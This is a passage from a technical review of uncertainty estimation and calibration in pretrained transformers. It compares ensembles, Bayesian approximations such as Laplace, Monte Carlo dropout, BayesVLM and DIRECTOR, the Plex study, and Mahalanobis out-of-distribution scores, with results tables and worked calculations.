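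Even the bfloat16 result probably overstates Hydra's speed relative to a single model. The original model took 23.1 seconds and one pruned model took 13.2, although pruning removed only 12% of the arithmetic, so the original was probably running less efficient attention code. Hydra took 1.9 times as long as one of its own pruned members.

### BERT and CLIP versions

For text, Gabetni and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, and kept half of its attention heads. To save computation, they built the deep ensemble from three classifiers that share one pretrained backbone, rather than pretraining a separate BERT for each. The deep ensemble therefore has the limitation that Hydra is meant to overcome.

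| Model | Accuracy | NLL | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single BERT | 92.55 | 0.27 | 70.16 |
| "Deep ensemble" with a shared backbone | 93.00 | 0.24 | 74.81 |
| LoRA ensemble | 92.89 | 0.28 | 70.83 |
| One pruned model, circuit | 92.78 | 0.33 | 75.04 |
| Hydra, Taylor | 93.00 | 0.29 | 71.85 |
| Hydra, circuit | 92.55 | 0.24 | 77.60 |

The test set has 872 reviews, so the accuracies differ by at most four reviews. The circuit version has the best AUROC, but its lead over the deep ensemble comes almost entirely from telling film reviews apart from Yelp and Amazon reviews. Its AUROC on those reviews was 70.97, against 61.42 for the deep ensemble, while on text from other tasks the two were almost equal. The labels "positive" and "negative" still apply to a restaurant review, so lower confidence on such reviews is useful only if the model makes more mistakes on them.

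Gabetni and colleagues also applied Hydra to an open version of CLIP without fine-tuning. For each member, they removed a total of 24 attention heads from the image and text encoders, choosing them with ImageNet and OOD images. The first three measures below are averages over nine datasets, and AUROC is for distinguishing ImageNet from OOD images.

| Model | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
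| Single CLIP | 73.65 | 0.98 | 0.087 | 70.76 |
| CLIP with temperature scaling | 73.65 | 0.90 | 0.040 | 70.76 |
| One pruned model, circuit | 71.91 | 0.99 | 0.040 | 76.88 |
| Hydra, circuit | 74.00 | 0.93 | 0.035 | 76.82 |

Ensembling clearly helped accuracy here, since Hydra regained the two points that a single pruned model lost. But a single pruned model again achieved essentially all of the AUROC improvement. Hydra's average ECE is lower than temperature scaling's only because of one dataset of satellite photographs, where Hydra's ECE was 0.077 and temperature scaling's was 0.155. Without that dataset, the averages are 0.030 for Hydra and 0.026 for temperature scaling. Combining the two methods lowers Hydra's NLL to 0.90, the same as temperature scaling alone.

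### Would one larger model do as well?

An ensemble takes more compute than one of its members, so a fair comparison is with a single larger model. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network on CIFAR-10. The two had nearly the same Brier score and tended to improve on the same images.

Abe and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between members has a special role in recognizing unfamiliar data. Members disagreed more on shifted images, but when their average uncertainty was the same, they disagreed nearly as much on familiar images as on shifted ones. The individual members' uncertainty therefore already contained most of the information about the shift that disagreement provided. The ensembles also weren't unusually robust, since they performed on shifted data as one would expect of a single model that did equally well on familiar data.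 These ensembles were trained from scratch, but in *Plex*, Tran and colleagues also compared ensemble size with model size for pretrained encoders.

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) gives a mathematical reason for this, using simple models that fit a linear function to random features of the input. The variance of one such model is roughly inversely proportional to its number of features. A model with M times as many features therefore reduces variance about as much as averaging M smaller models. In the paper's tests with neural networks, deep ensembles also performed about as well as single models with as many parameters as the whole ensemble.

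Disagreement between ensemble members may also be less informative in larger models. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) found that disagreement shrinks as networks get wider, including in vision transformers. Kirsch proposes that a large network already behaves like an average of many smaller ones. If ten independent predictions each have a variance of 0.16, their average has a variance of only 0.016, so two such averages will nearly agree even when the smaller models inside them don't. He recovered some of the lost disagreement by splitting a large network into varied parts.

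*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compares ensembles and larger models at equal training compute. Under the scaling law it uses, the best amount of training data grows in proportion to model size, so training compute grows with the square of model size. Four models therefore take as much compute to train as one model of twice the size. The fitted curves predict that ensembles will have a lower loss than the larger model beyond some scale, but most of the ensembles in the paper still had a higher loss.

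## What do Bayesian approximations add to a pretrained encoder?

Bayesian approximations estimate the range of plausible models from a single trained network, whereas an ensemble needs several. They do this by working out which other weights would have fitted the training data about as well. Most of them improve calibration, but temperature scaling usually improves it more and takes almost no computation. The clearest exception is a method for CLIP.

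### Averaging over plausible weights

Let θ stand for all of a network's weights and D for its training data. The ideal Bayesian prediction is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ,

which averages the predictions of every possible set of weights. Each set counts in proportion to its posterior probability, p(θ | D), which Bayes' rule gives as

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D).

The prior, p(θ), describes which weights were plausible before training. Ordinary weight decay corresponds to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. The likelihood, p(D | θ), measures how well the weights predict the training labels.

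The likelihood and the prior are easy to compute for one set of weights. But p(D) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all possible sets, and ViT-B/16 has 86 million weights. Even if each weight could take only two values, the sum would have 2 to the power of 86 million terms. A transformer's output also depends on its weights in too complicated a way for a formula to replace the sum.

Practical methods therefore use a few random samples of the weights, or assume that the weights or logits follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). In a two-class problem with a single logit of mean m and variance v, the averaged confidence is approximately

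sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8)),

where sigmoid(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ). This is called the probit approximation. For a mean logit of 3, it gives the following results.

| Variance of the logit | Confidence | Equivalent temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 1.60 |
| 25 | 0.71 | 3.29 |

The last column follows from the formula because dividing m by √(1 + πv/8) is the same as temperature scaling with that number. In this approximation, a Bayesian method gives each input its own temperature. If the variance is similar for all inputs, a single temperature could do the same. Because the temperature is never below 1, the method also can't correct underconfidence, which was the main problem with several recent vision models.

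The variance can, however, separate model uncertainty from data uncertainty. A confidence of 0.71 can come from a mean logit of 3 with variance 25, which is model uncertainty, or from a mean logit of 0.91 with no variance, which is data uncertainty.

### Monte Carlo dropout

During training, dropout sets a randomly chosen share p of a layer's numbers to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p, which keeps the average the same. Developers normally switch dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs each input through the network M times with different numbers randomly set to zero, and averages the predicted probabilities. It needs no retraining, but takes M times as much computation as a single prediction.

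The variance that dropout produces isn't always a good guide to model uncertainty. Suppose dropout acts on the inputs to a linear head, and a logit of 3 is the sum of two contributions, 2 and 1. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the variance of the logit is (0.1/0.9) × (2² + 1²) = 0.56. If the same logit is the sum of 300 contributions of 0.01, the variance is only 0.003. The second input might be just as unfamiliar as the first, but its variance is lower because its logit depends less on any single contribution.

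*UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) compared Monte Carlo dropout with other methods on BERT-base. The tasks were deciding whether a passage answers a question (SQuAD 2.0), natural language inference (MNLI) and classifying film reviews (SST-2). All values are ECE.

| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.187 | 0.082 | 0.053 | 0.107 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.079 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.037 |
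| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 0.160 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.089 |
| Ensemble of five fine-tuned copies | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.037 | 0.089 |
| SNGP (explained below) | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| UAT-LITE | 0.165 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.096 |
| UAT-LITE with temperature scaling | 0.076 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.038 |

Ten dropout passes had the same average ECE as five fine-tuned copies. Temperature scaling did much better than either, as Xiao and colleagues also found. The dropout result also depends on the rates used. With rates of 0.1 for the word embeddings, 0.2 for attention and 0.3 for the MLPs, average ECE rose to 0.116, worse than with no dropout.

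UAT-LITE, the paper's proposed method, uses dropout to change the attention inside the encoder. It measures how much each word's embedding varies between passes by averaging the standard deviation over the embedding's entries. It then multiplies the word's attention scores by exp(−λU), where U is that average and λ is a fixed positive number. Each pass uses the U estimated from earlier passes.

In the default version, all of a word's attention scores shrink by the same factor, so its attention weights become more even. For example, scores of 2 and 0 give attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Halving the scores to 1 and 0 changes the weights to 0.73 and 0.27. This is meant to make the encoder commit less strongly when a word's representation is unstable.

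It is doubtful whether U measures that. Dropout gives each entry of an embedding a standard deviation proportional to the entry's size, whether or not the word is familiar. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation between U and the length of the embedding vector, but also almost none between U and the entropy of the predictions on SQuAD.

UAT-LITE's results are also weak. The abstract says ECE fell by about 20% on average, but the averages in the table fall by only 10%, and plain Monte Carlo dropout with the same number of passes does better. In a separate single-run test of BERT-base on SQuAD, ECE fell by 52%, compared with 12% in the main experiment, so the benefit seems to vary a lot between runs or set-ups. On BERT-large, UAT-LITE raised ECE by 13%.

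### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation measures how far the trained weights could move before the fit to the training data got noticeably worse. It replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights θ*:

p(θ | D) ≈ N(θ*, Σ), with Σ = (H + λI)⁻¹.

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the strength of the prior. For a single weight with λ = 1, a curvature of 99 gives a variance of 0.01. If the loss is flat, the data provide no information about the weight, so its variance stays at the prior value of 1.

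The full Hessian of ViT-B/16 would have about 7 quadrillion entries, so developers often apply the method only to the last layer. Even a linear head with 768 inputs and 1,000 classes has a Hessian of 590 billion entries. A Kronecker factorization approximates it with two matrices, 768 by 768 for the inputs and 1,000 by 1,000 for the outputs, which have 1.6 million entries in total.

The logit's variance then depends on the representation z. It is larger when z is long or points in a direction that was rare in the training data. This limits confidence on extreme inputs. Suppose a representation gives a mean logit of 3 with variance 4, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.87. A representation ten times as long in the same direction gives a mean of 30 and a variance of 400. An ordinary head would give a confidence of almost 1, but the Laplace version gives 0.92, and the confidence stays at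 0.92 if z gets even longer.

A last-layer Bayesian approximation ignores uncertainty in the encoder's weights. If the encoder maps an unfamiliar input to a z similar to those seen in training, the predictive variance stays low. The approximation is also specific to one head, so a decoder would need its own.

### Laplace for LoRA weights

A Bayesian approximation can include the encoder's deeper layers by using LoRA, which adds a small trained correction BA to each fixed weight matrix W. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Laplace-LoRA, which applies the Laplace approximation to these corrections in all layers. The paper argues for a Bayesian treatment of fine-tuning because fine-tuning often leaves a model badly calibrated, whereas pretraining datasets are so large that a Bayesian treatment may add little there.

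*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, sets out the steps:

1. Fine-tune A and B in the usual way.
2. Fit a Gaussian with covariance Σ around the trained values, leaving W fixed.
3. For each new input, compute the matrix J, which describes how much each logit would change if each LoRA weight changed slightly. The covariance of the logits is JΣJᵀ.
4. Draw sets of logits from the Gaussian with that covariance, centred on the model's ordinary logits, and average their softmax probabilities.

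Laplace-LoRA doesn't change the fine-tuned weights, so developers can combine it with any good fine-tuning recipe. But the third step takes a lot of compute, because it requires backpropagation (computing gradients through the network) for every prediction. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes this and adds that the Kronecker factors still take so much memory that the original method has to compress them further.

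Two later methods change different parts of this procedure. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) learns the uncertainty during fine-tuning, which avoids computing the Hessian. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) estimates the curvature around a fixed model without training adapters.

### BayesVLM

Baumann, Li and colleagues (2024) adapted the Laplace approximation to CLIP and SigLIP in *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models*. In these models, two final matrices, P and Q, project the outputs of the image and text encoders into a shared space, where the model compares them. Their method, BayesVLM, puts a Gaussian distribution over P and Q and treats all earlier weights as known exactly.

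The usual Bayesian set-up requires independent examples, but CLIP is trained to match each image to its own caption among all the captions in a batch, so its training loss doesn't treat them independently. Baumann and colleagues therefore hold the captions fixed when they estimate the uncertainty in P, and hold the images fixed for Q. This ignores interactions between the two matrices, which they found to be moderate in their tests.

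BayesVLM estimates the curvature from 327,000 image–text pairs. Because this is a small part of the training data, it multiplies the result by a number to account for the missing examples, chosen to minimize NLL on labelled ImageNet images. It chooses λ, the strength of the prior, to maximize an estimate of p(D). BayesVLM therefore fits two numbers, compared with one for temperature scaling, and its correction varies with the image and the class names.

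The projected vectors now have variances, which reduce the expected similarity. Suppose the image vector has a mean of length 1 and the variances of its entries add up to 0.21. The method then divides the image's similarity to every class name by √1.21 = 1.1. It also computes the variance of each similarity and applies a multiclass version of the probit formula.

The following averages are for a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 image encoder on seven datasets, including ones of flowers, food and scenes. Both corrections were fitted on labelled ImageNet images.

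| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.0 | 0.062 | 1.09 |
| Temperature scaling | 74.0 | 0.038 | 1.02 |
| BayesVLM | 74.2 | 0.023 | 1.02 |

BayesVLM improved calibration on all seven datasets and had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on each. The temperature fitted on ImageNet made calibration slightly worse on CIFAR-10 and the food photographs. So BayesVLM's fitted correction carried over to new datasets better than a single temperature did. The two methods had the same average NLL, so BayesVLM's probabilities as a whole weren't clearly better.

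The method also works without access to the original training data. When the researchers estimated the curvature from a different public dataset, average ECE stayed at 0.023, although ECE on the scene photographs rose from 0.021 to 0.039.

They then tested whether the uncertainty helps in active learning, where a model selects which images people should label for further training. Selecting images by model uncertainty generally led to better models than selecting them at random or by prediction entropy. The accuracy advantage over entropy disappeared on two datasets when the entropy method was also limited to images resembling the target data. Temperature scaling has no comparable use because it doesn't separate model uncertainty from data uncertainty.

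### Gaussian-process last layers

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel k(x, x′) sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are related, and usually shrinks as the inputs get further apart. After one training example at x′, the variance at a new input x is

k(x, x) − k(x, x′)² / (k(x′, x′) + noise).

With one training example, a noise level of 0.1 and the kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two inputs, the variance is 0.09 at the training example and 0.67 at distance 1 from it. At distance 3 it is practically 1, its value before any training, because the example contains almost no information about inputs that far away. Far from the data, the predicted mean under this kernel also returns to its starting value, usually zero. Confidence in a two-class problem then falls to 0.5, whereas with the last-layer Laplace approximation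 it could stay at 0.92.

SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) replaces the linear head with an approximate Gaussian process. It computes fixed random cosine features from z, applies a linear layer to them, and estimates the variance with a Laplace approximation. It produces a prediction and its variance in a single pass through the network.

This only helps if distances between representations reflect meaningful differences between inputs. An ordinary encoder can map a coyote and a dog to nearly the same z, because its training doesn't require it to separate them. SNGP therefore uses spectral normalization, which limits how much a layer can stretch its input. Many layers compute x + g(x). If g's outputs for any two inputs are at most half as far apart as the inputs, the whole layer's outputs are between 0.5 and 1.5 times as far apart as the inputs, so the layer can't map two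 different inputs to the same point. The guarantee weakens with every layer, and it applies to distances between input vectors, which don't always reflect differences that matter to people.

SNGP had by far the lowest average ECE in Hossain and colleagues' comparison, but its ECE of 0.001 on SQuAD is suspiciously low. With 5,937 test questions, a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of about 0.005 by chance, even if all its predictions fell into one bin. Nearly constant confidence can produce a very low ECE, and the comparison doesn't include SNGP's accuracy or Brier score, which could rule this out. Hossain and colleagues also warn that SNGP's calibration is sensitive to its implementation. On clean images, the Gaussian-process heads on satellite encoders had a higher ECE than linear heads. *Plex* uses Gaussian-process layers at a much larger scale.

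### Attention as a Gaussian process

Gaussian processes can also replace parts of the encoder itself. A Gaussian process's mean prediction is a weighted sum, like an attention head's output, but its weights come from a kernel. If a kernel supplies the attention weights, the head's output can serve as the mean of a Gaussian process, which also has a variance.

*Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes two Bayesian approximations. One of them, sparse Gaussian process attention (SGPA), computes the mean and covariance of each attention head's output, draws a random output from the distribution they define, and passes it to the next layer. Repeating the sampling gives a range of predictions.

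A kernel has to be symmetric, so in SGPA the match between "dog" and "barked" must be the same in both directions, which ordinary attention doesn't require. KEP-SVGP avoids this restriction by using two Gaussian processes. If K is the asymmetric matrix of matches, then KKᵀ and KᵀK are both symmetric, and each can serve as the kernel for one of the processes. The method keeps only the most important directions of K, which makes the matrices easy to invert, and combines the outputs of the two processes.

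Dao and colleagues compared these methods with simpler ones and with their own method, DIRECTOR. They used a 7-layer ViT with about 6 million parameters for images and a 5-layer transformer with 3.4 million for text. IMDB contains film reviews, and CoLA contains sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Accuracy is in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE | IMDB accuracy | IMDB ECE | CoLA ECE |
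|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 83.8 | 0.125 | 52.9 | 0.307 | 85.6 | 0.070 | 0.264 |
| Temperature scaling | 83.8 | 0.092 | 52.9 | 0.171 | 85.6 | 0.029 | 0.232 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.1 | 0.095 | 53.5 | 0.259 | 86.0 | 0.042 | 0.250 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 83.8 | 0.082 | 52.3 | 0.185 | 85.6 | 0.058 | 0.244 |
| SGPA | 75.6 | 0.019 | 52.8 | 0.103 | 85.4 | 0.060 | 0.262 |
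| KEP-SVGP | 84.5 | 0.109 | 57.1 | 0.213 | 85.8 | 0.055 | 0.250 |
| DIRECTOR | 84.7 | 0.052 | 60.9 | 0.214 | 87.1 | 0.032 | 0.129 |

SGPA has the lowest ECE on both image datasets, but on CIFAR-10 it loses eight points of accuracy and has the worst Brier score. Applying KEP-SVGP to all seven layers of the image model, instead of only the last one or two, also reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10, to 82.7%, with an ECE of 0.070.

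Dao and colleagues call these models pretrained in an unusual sense. The CIFAR-10 model, for example, was trained only on CIFAR-10. This probably explains its low accuracy, since the pretrained ViT-B/16 in their larger experiment reached 97.9%.

### How DIRECTOR works

Gaussian-process attention models the uncertainty of each layer separately. The MLPs between the attention steps have no uncertainty of their own. Dao and colleagues found that the correlation between early and late representations fell quickly in KEP-SVGP, and they argue that this is why the model loses accuracy.

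DIRECTOR first regroups the layers so that each block starts with an MLP and ends with attention. This doesn't change the computation, but every block now ends with a Gaussian distribution. If X₇ is the input to a seven-layer network and X₀ is its final representation, block t is a random step from Xₜ to Xₜ₋₁ with a known mean and variance.

A sequence of random steps like this resembles a diffusion model, a type of image generator that turns noise into a picture by applying one network many times. DIRECTOR therefore trains a single transformer block to imitate all seven steps, giving it the step number as an extra input. The training loss has terms for matching the means, matching the variances, and classifying the examples correctly. To make a prediction, DIRECTOR applies the block seven times, draws a random representation at each step, and passes the last one to the head. For images,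 the new network has 2.7 million parameters, less than half as many as the original.

DIRECTOR has the best Brier score in the comparison on all four datasets. But temperature scaling has a lower ECE on CIFAR-100 and IMDB, and may have performed worse than it should have on the other two. On CIFAR-10, it only reduced ECE from 0.125 to 0.092, although the 5,000 images used to fit the temperature came from the same dataset as the test images. In Guo and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-100, it removed more than 90% of the calibration error. The fit on CIFAR-10 may not have found the best temperature. Dao and colleagues also applied temperature scaling to the version of DIRECTOR built from the ordinary ViT. Its ECE on CIFAR-10 was then 0.057, still lower than the temperature-scaled ViT's 0.092.

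It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from modelling uncertainty. An ordinary ViT has no variances to imitate, so the researchers switched off the variance term when using one. ECE still fell from 0.125 to 0.097, and accuracy rose from 83.8% to 85.7%. Training the same small network to copy the ViT's predictions (knowledge distillation, a standard technique) gave about half of that gain in accuracy. The researchers also used test results to choose the weights of the loss terms, which may make DIRECTOR look somewhat better than it is.

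The advantage mostly disappears under distribution shift. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the four versions of DIRECTOR had an ECE between 0.207 and 0.223, compared with 0.243 for the ordinary ViT. Last-layer Laplace had an ECE of 0.175, and it also had better accuracy and a better Brier score than every DIRECTOR version.

### Cost and larger encoders

The table shows prediction times relative to one ordinary model. The figure for Monte Carlo dropout is the number of passes, and the others are measurements from the papers.

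| Method | Relative prediction time | Largest transformer tested |
|---|---|---|
| BayesVLM | under 1.05 | CLIP with a ViT-H/14 |
| DIRECTOR | 1.3 | Qwen-2.5 decoder, 494 million parameters (last three blocks only) |
| KEP-SVGP, all layers | 1.6 | 7-layer ViT, 6 million parameters |
| SGPA | 3.4 | 7-layer ViT, 6 million parameters |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | about 10 | BERT-type encoders, at least 110 million parameters |
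| UAT-LITE, ten passes | 22.7 | BERT-large, 335 million parameters |

Temperature scaling adds practically no time, so a Bayesian method has to offer something more to justify the added computation. BayesVLM does, because it has a lower ECE on new datasets and also measures model uncertainty. Ten-pass dropout is harder to justify when time matters, because an ensemble of five models had the same average ECE on BERT with half the passes. However, dropout avoids fine-tuning and storing five models.

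Ordinary ensembles also did better than DIRECTOR. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of ordinary ViTs reached 87.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.027, compared with DIRECTOR's 84.7% and 0.052. On IMDB, an ensemble was slightly better on both measures. An ensemble takes longer to run, but it can take about as long to train. Training one ViT took 3.9 hours, so a two-member ensemble would take 7.7 hours, compared with 8.3 hours to train a model with KEP-SVGP in its last layer and then convert it with DIRECTOR.

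Dao and colleagues tested DIRECTOR on a large pretrained vision encoder only once, using a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. It reduced ECE from 0.180 to 0.016, while accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.2%. A model that is right 97.9% of the time can't be overconfident by more than about 0.02 on average, so nearly all of the original error must have been underconfidence. DIRECTOR therefore improved calibration by raising confidence rather than adding uncertainty, and a single temperature below 1 might have done much the same. When they converted the last three blocks of Qwen-2.5, a 494-million-parameter decoder used to classify film reviews, ECE fell only from 0.059 to 0.055.

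The largest models in these studies are text decoders fine-tuned with LoRA. *Bayesian-LoRA* evaluates models with 7 to 30 billion parameters on commonsense reasoning, text generation and mathematics, and reports better NLL with competitive accuracy.

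## Does reliability gained in pretraining carry over to new tasks?

Developers pretrain an encoder once and use it for many tasks, so making it more reliable during pretraining could help every later task. The gains mostly carry over for accuracy under distribution shift and for OOD detection, but less dependably for calibration. Some researchers also pretrain the uncertainty score itself, so that it works on new images without further training. These scores can identify ambiguous images, but they don't show whether a new task is unlike the pretraining data.

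### Plex

The broadest test is *Plex*, in which Tran and colleagues evaluated pretrained transformers on 40 datasets of images and text. They fine-tuned models on 14 of the datasets and used the other 26 only for tests on shifted data. There are ten types of task, in three groups:

- **Uncertainty:** calibration, selective prediction, OOD detection, and label uncertainty, which asks whether the model's probabilities match the spread of labels that people give to an ambiguous image.
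- **Robust generalization:** accuracy and proper scores on familiar data, under covariate shift and under subpopulation shift.
- **Adaptation (images only):** learning from a few examples, being uncertain in the right places after a few examples, and active learning.

The image models are ViT Small, Base and Large, with 22, 87 and 325 million parameters. Tran and colleagues pretrained them on the full ImageNet collection or on JFT, a web dataset with up to 4 billion images. The text models are versions of T5 with 77 to 880 million parameters. T5 processes text with an encoder and generates its answer with a decoder.

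The Plex recipe adds BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, to the last few layers of these models. It also replaces the linear last layer with one that gives the logits a probability distribution. Tran and colleagues tried several combinations and ranked them on 139 measures for images and 54 for text.

For images, the best combination used BatchEnsemble in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and added a heteroscedastic last layer (explained below) in fine-tuning. For text, the best combination was BatchEnsemble with a Gaussian-process last layer. To save computation, the text model started from the published T5 weights, and both components were added only in fine-tuning.

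The recipe roughly halved ECE on familiar images, where ECE was already below 0.025, and lowered it by about 0.03 on shifted ones. But the combination that did best on average didn't do best on every task. A deep ensemble with Gaussian-process layers almost always did better on two of the three text tasks, using about ten times as much compute. Monte Carlo dropout did best on the third, detecting toxic comments.

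One of the text tasks also requires linked predictions. Given a user's request, T5 must write three tokens that name the general area, the service and the specific intent. Some test requests belong to a known service but have an intent that was missing from training. The plain model detected these with an AUROC of 0.877, BatchEnsemble with 0.909, and the full Plex recipe with 0.890, so the Gaussian-process layer removed more than half of BatchEnsemble's improvement.

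### The heteroscedastic last layer

An ordinary head computes one logit per class. A heteroscedastic last layer computes a mean and a covariance matrix for the logits, both of which depend on the representation z:

logits ~ N(μ(z), Σ(z))

It then draws several sets of logits from this distribution and averages their softmax probabilities. "Heteroscedastic" means the amount of noise differs between inputs.

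A Bayesian last layer also gives the logits a Gaussian distribution, but its variance represents model uncertainty. The heteroscedastic layer models data uncertainty by learning the variance that best fits the labels. If annotators keep disagreeing about a certain kind of photograph, the variance for that kind stays high however many examples the model is trained on.

The covariance matrix also describes which classes people confuse. For an image of a small long-haired dog, it can represent noise that raises the Shih Tzu logit while lowering the Lhasa Apso logit. With 1,000 classes, a full matrix would have a million entries for every image, so the layer uses an approximation built from a few columns.

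To test this, Tran and colleagues collected the individual ratings behind a relabelled ImageNet test set. They compared the annotators' label distribution for each image with the model's probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. Models with the heteroscedastic layer came closer to the annotators than the plain model. Plex was second only to deep ensembles, but it did less well on a similar test with CIFAR-10.

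### What has to happen during pretraining

Tran and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble worked better when used in both pretraining and fine-tuning than in fine-tuning alone. They found the same for deep ensembles. The scores below are averages over many image tasks, scaled so that 100 is best.

| Model | Prediction score | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 91.13 | 92.71 |
| Four models fine-tuned from one pretrained network | 91.41 | 92.83 |
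| Four separately pretrained models | 91.99 | 93.44 |

The ensemble with a shared start achieved about a third of the possible gain in prediction and only a sixth of the possible gain in uncertainty. This agrees with Sadrtdinov and colleagues' results on accuracy. It may also explain why BatchEnsemble performed like a single model in Gabetni and colleagues' comparison, where it was added only after the encoder had been pretrained.

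The last layers could be left out of pretraining. Adding the heteroscedastic layer only in fine-tuning worked at least as well on every dataset as using it in both stages. This surprised Tran and colleagues, because the layer had improved predictions on JFT, the pretraining dataset. A likely reason is that fine-tuning replaces the head and keeps only the encoder. The pretraining head's better handling of noisy labels is then lost unless it also improved the encoder, which it apparently didn't.

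Tran and colleagues also compared larger ensembles with larger models. Moving up one model size, from Small to Base or from Base to Large, takes about four times as much computation. Adding members to an ensemble always helped, but the larger model usually did better than an ensemble of four smaller ones. A team with a fixed amount of computation would therefore usually do better to use a larger encoder.

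### Pretraining loss predicts most things except calibration

If lower pretraining loss consistently led to more reliable models, developers could choose an encoder by its loss alone. Tran and colleagues therefore correlated models' training loss with their average scores on the image tasks. A correlation of −1 would mean that lower loss always goes with a proportionally higher score.

| Training loss on | Overall | Robust generalization | Uncertainty | Adaptation |
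|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFT (pretraining) | −0.98 | −0.97 | −0.76 | −0.98 |
| ImageNet (fine-tuning) | −0.57 | −0.96 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-100 (fine-tuning) | −0.52 | −0.97 | −0.27 | −0.36 |

Tran and colleagues found that pretraining loss predicted overall reliability almost perfectly, but uncertainty less well. Fine-tuning loss barely predicted uncertainty. Validation loss on the pretraining data predicted individual measures well, except for ECE and the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones. OOD detection, by contrast, had a correlation of 0.99 with predictive performance.

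The overall correlation is partly to be expected, because many of the measures in the overall score are forms of accuracy or log-likelihood, which a model with a lower loss should be good at anyway. Calibration has little influence on the score, so a model could be clearly worse calibrated than another and still have almost the same overall score. The score includes calibration as 100 minus ECE in percent. On familiar images, every model's ECE was below 2.5%, so models could differ by at most 2.5 points on a few of the 139 measures.

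Tran and colleagues found that larger models and those pretrained on JFT had lower average ECE, but Minderer and colleagues found that more pretraining data made no difference. Minderer and colleagues compared models after temperature scaling, whereas Tran and colleagues used unadjusted probabilities, so some of the benefit of JFT may come from reducing a uniform bias that temperature scaling would also remove.

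### When the new task looks nothing like the old one

Retinal scans look very different from web photographs. Tran and colleagues fine-tuned Large models on scans from the United States to detect diabetic eye disease, then tested them on American scans and on scans from India taken with different equipment. They compared the models with the best earlier results from ResNet-50s trained from scratch.

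| Model | Accuracy, US | NLL, US | Accuracy, India | NLL, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single ResNet-50, no pretraining | 90.9% | 0.29 | 86.8% | 1.07 |
| Best ResNet-50 ensemble, no pretraining | 91.6% | 0.25 | 87.6% | 0.92 |
| Plain ViT, pretrained on JFT | 88.7% | 0.30 | 85.5% | 0.49 |
| Plex, pretrained on JFT | 90.0% | 0.28 | 88.8% | 0.45 |

On American scans, the pretrained models were no better than a good network trained from scratch. On Indian scans, the plain ViT was less accurate than the ResNets but had about half their NLL. These results suggest that pretraining on web photographs makes the probabilities much less wrong under shift, even where it doesn't improve the diagnoses, but they don't isolate the effect of pretraining because the architectures also differ.

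Selective prediction on the Indian scans was still flawed. Accuracy should rise as a model passes more of its doubtful cases to a doctor, but for every model, accuracy fell after a certain point because some confident answers were wrong and some doubtful ones were right.

Calibration also transferred poorly when the new task had few labelled examples. With 1 to 25 examples per class, ECE was about the same for all the pretraining methods, and a larger pretraining dataset didn't significantly change it. OOD detection improved with BatchEnsemble, so the encoder carried over something useful, but a head trained on so few examples still couldn't give well-calibrated probabilities.

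Uncertainty was more useful in active learning, where the model selects which images to label next. It selected those with the smallest gap between its two highest class probabilities. For models without pretraining, this was no better than choosing images at random. On four datasets, Plex models pretrained on JFT reached the same accuracy with 10% to 38% fewer labels than they needed with random selection.

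### Distances between representations

An encoder can also help to flag unfamiliar inputs without a trained head. The Mahalanobis score measures how far a new input's representation lies from those of the familiar classes, relative to their normal spread. Developers first compute the average representation μₖ of each class k, then a single covariance matrix Σ for the spread of examples around their class averages. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

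MD(z) = minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

Suppose the representations of each class have a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another. A new image that lies 2 away from the class average in the first direction scores 2²/4 = 1. If it lies 2 away in the second direction, where familiar images vary less, it scores 2²/0.25 = 16.

The relative Mahalanobis score refines this by subtracting the distance to a single distribution fitted to all the familiar images. This removes the effect of unusual features unrelated to class. For example, suppose one direction reflects brightness and has a variance of 1 both within each class and overall. A very dark photograph of an ordinary dog might lie 3 away from the average in this direction, which adds 3² = 9 to both distances and cancels out in the subtraction.

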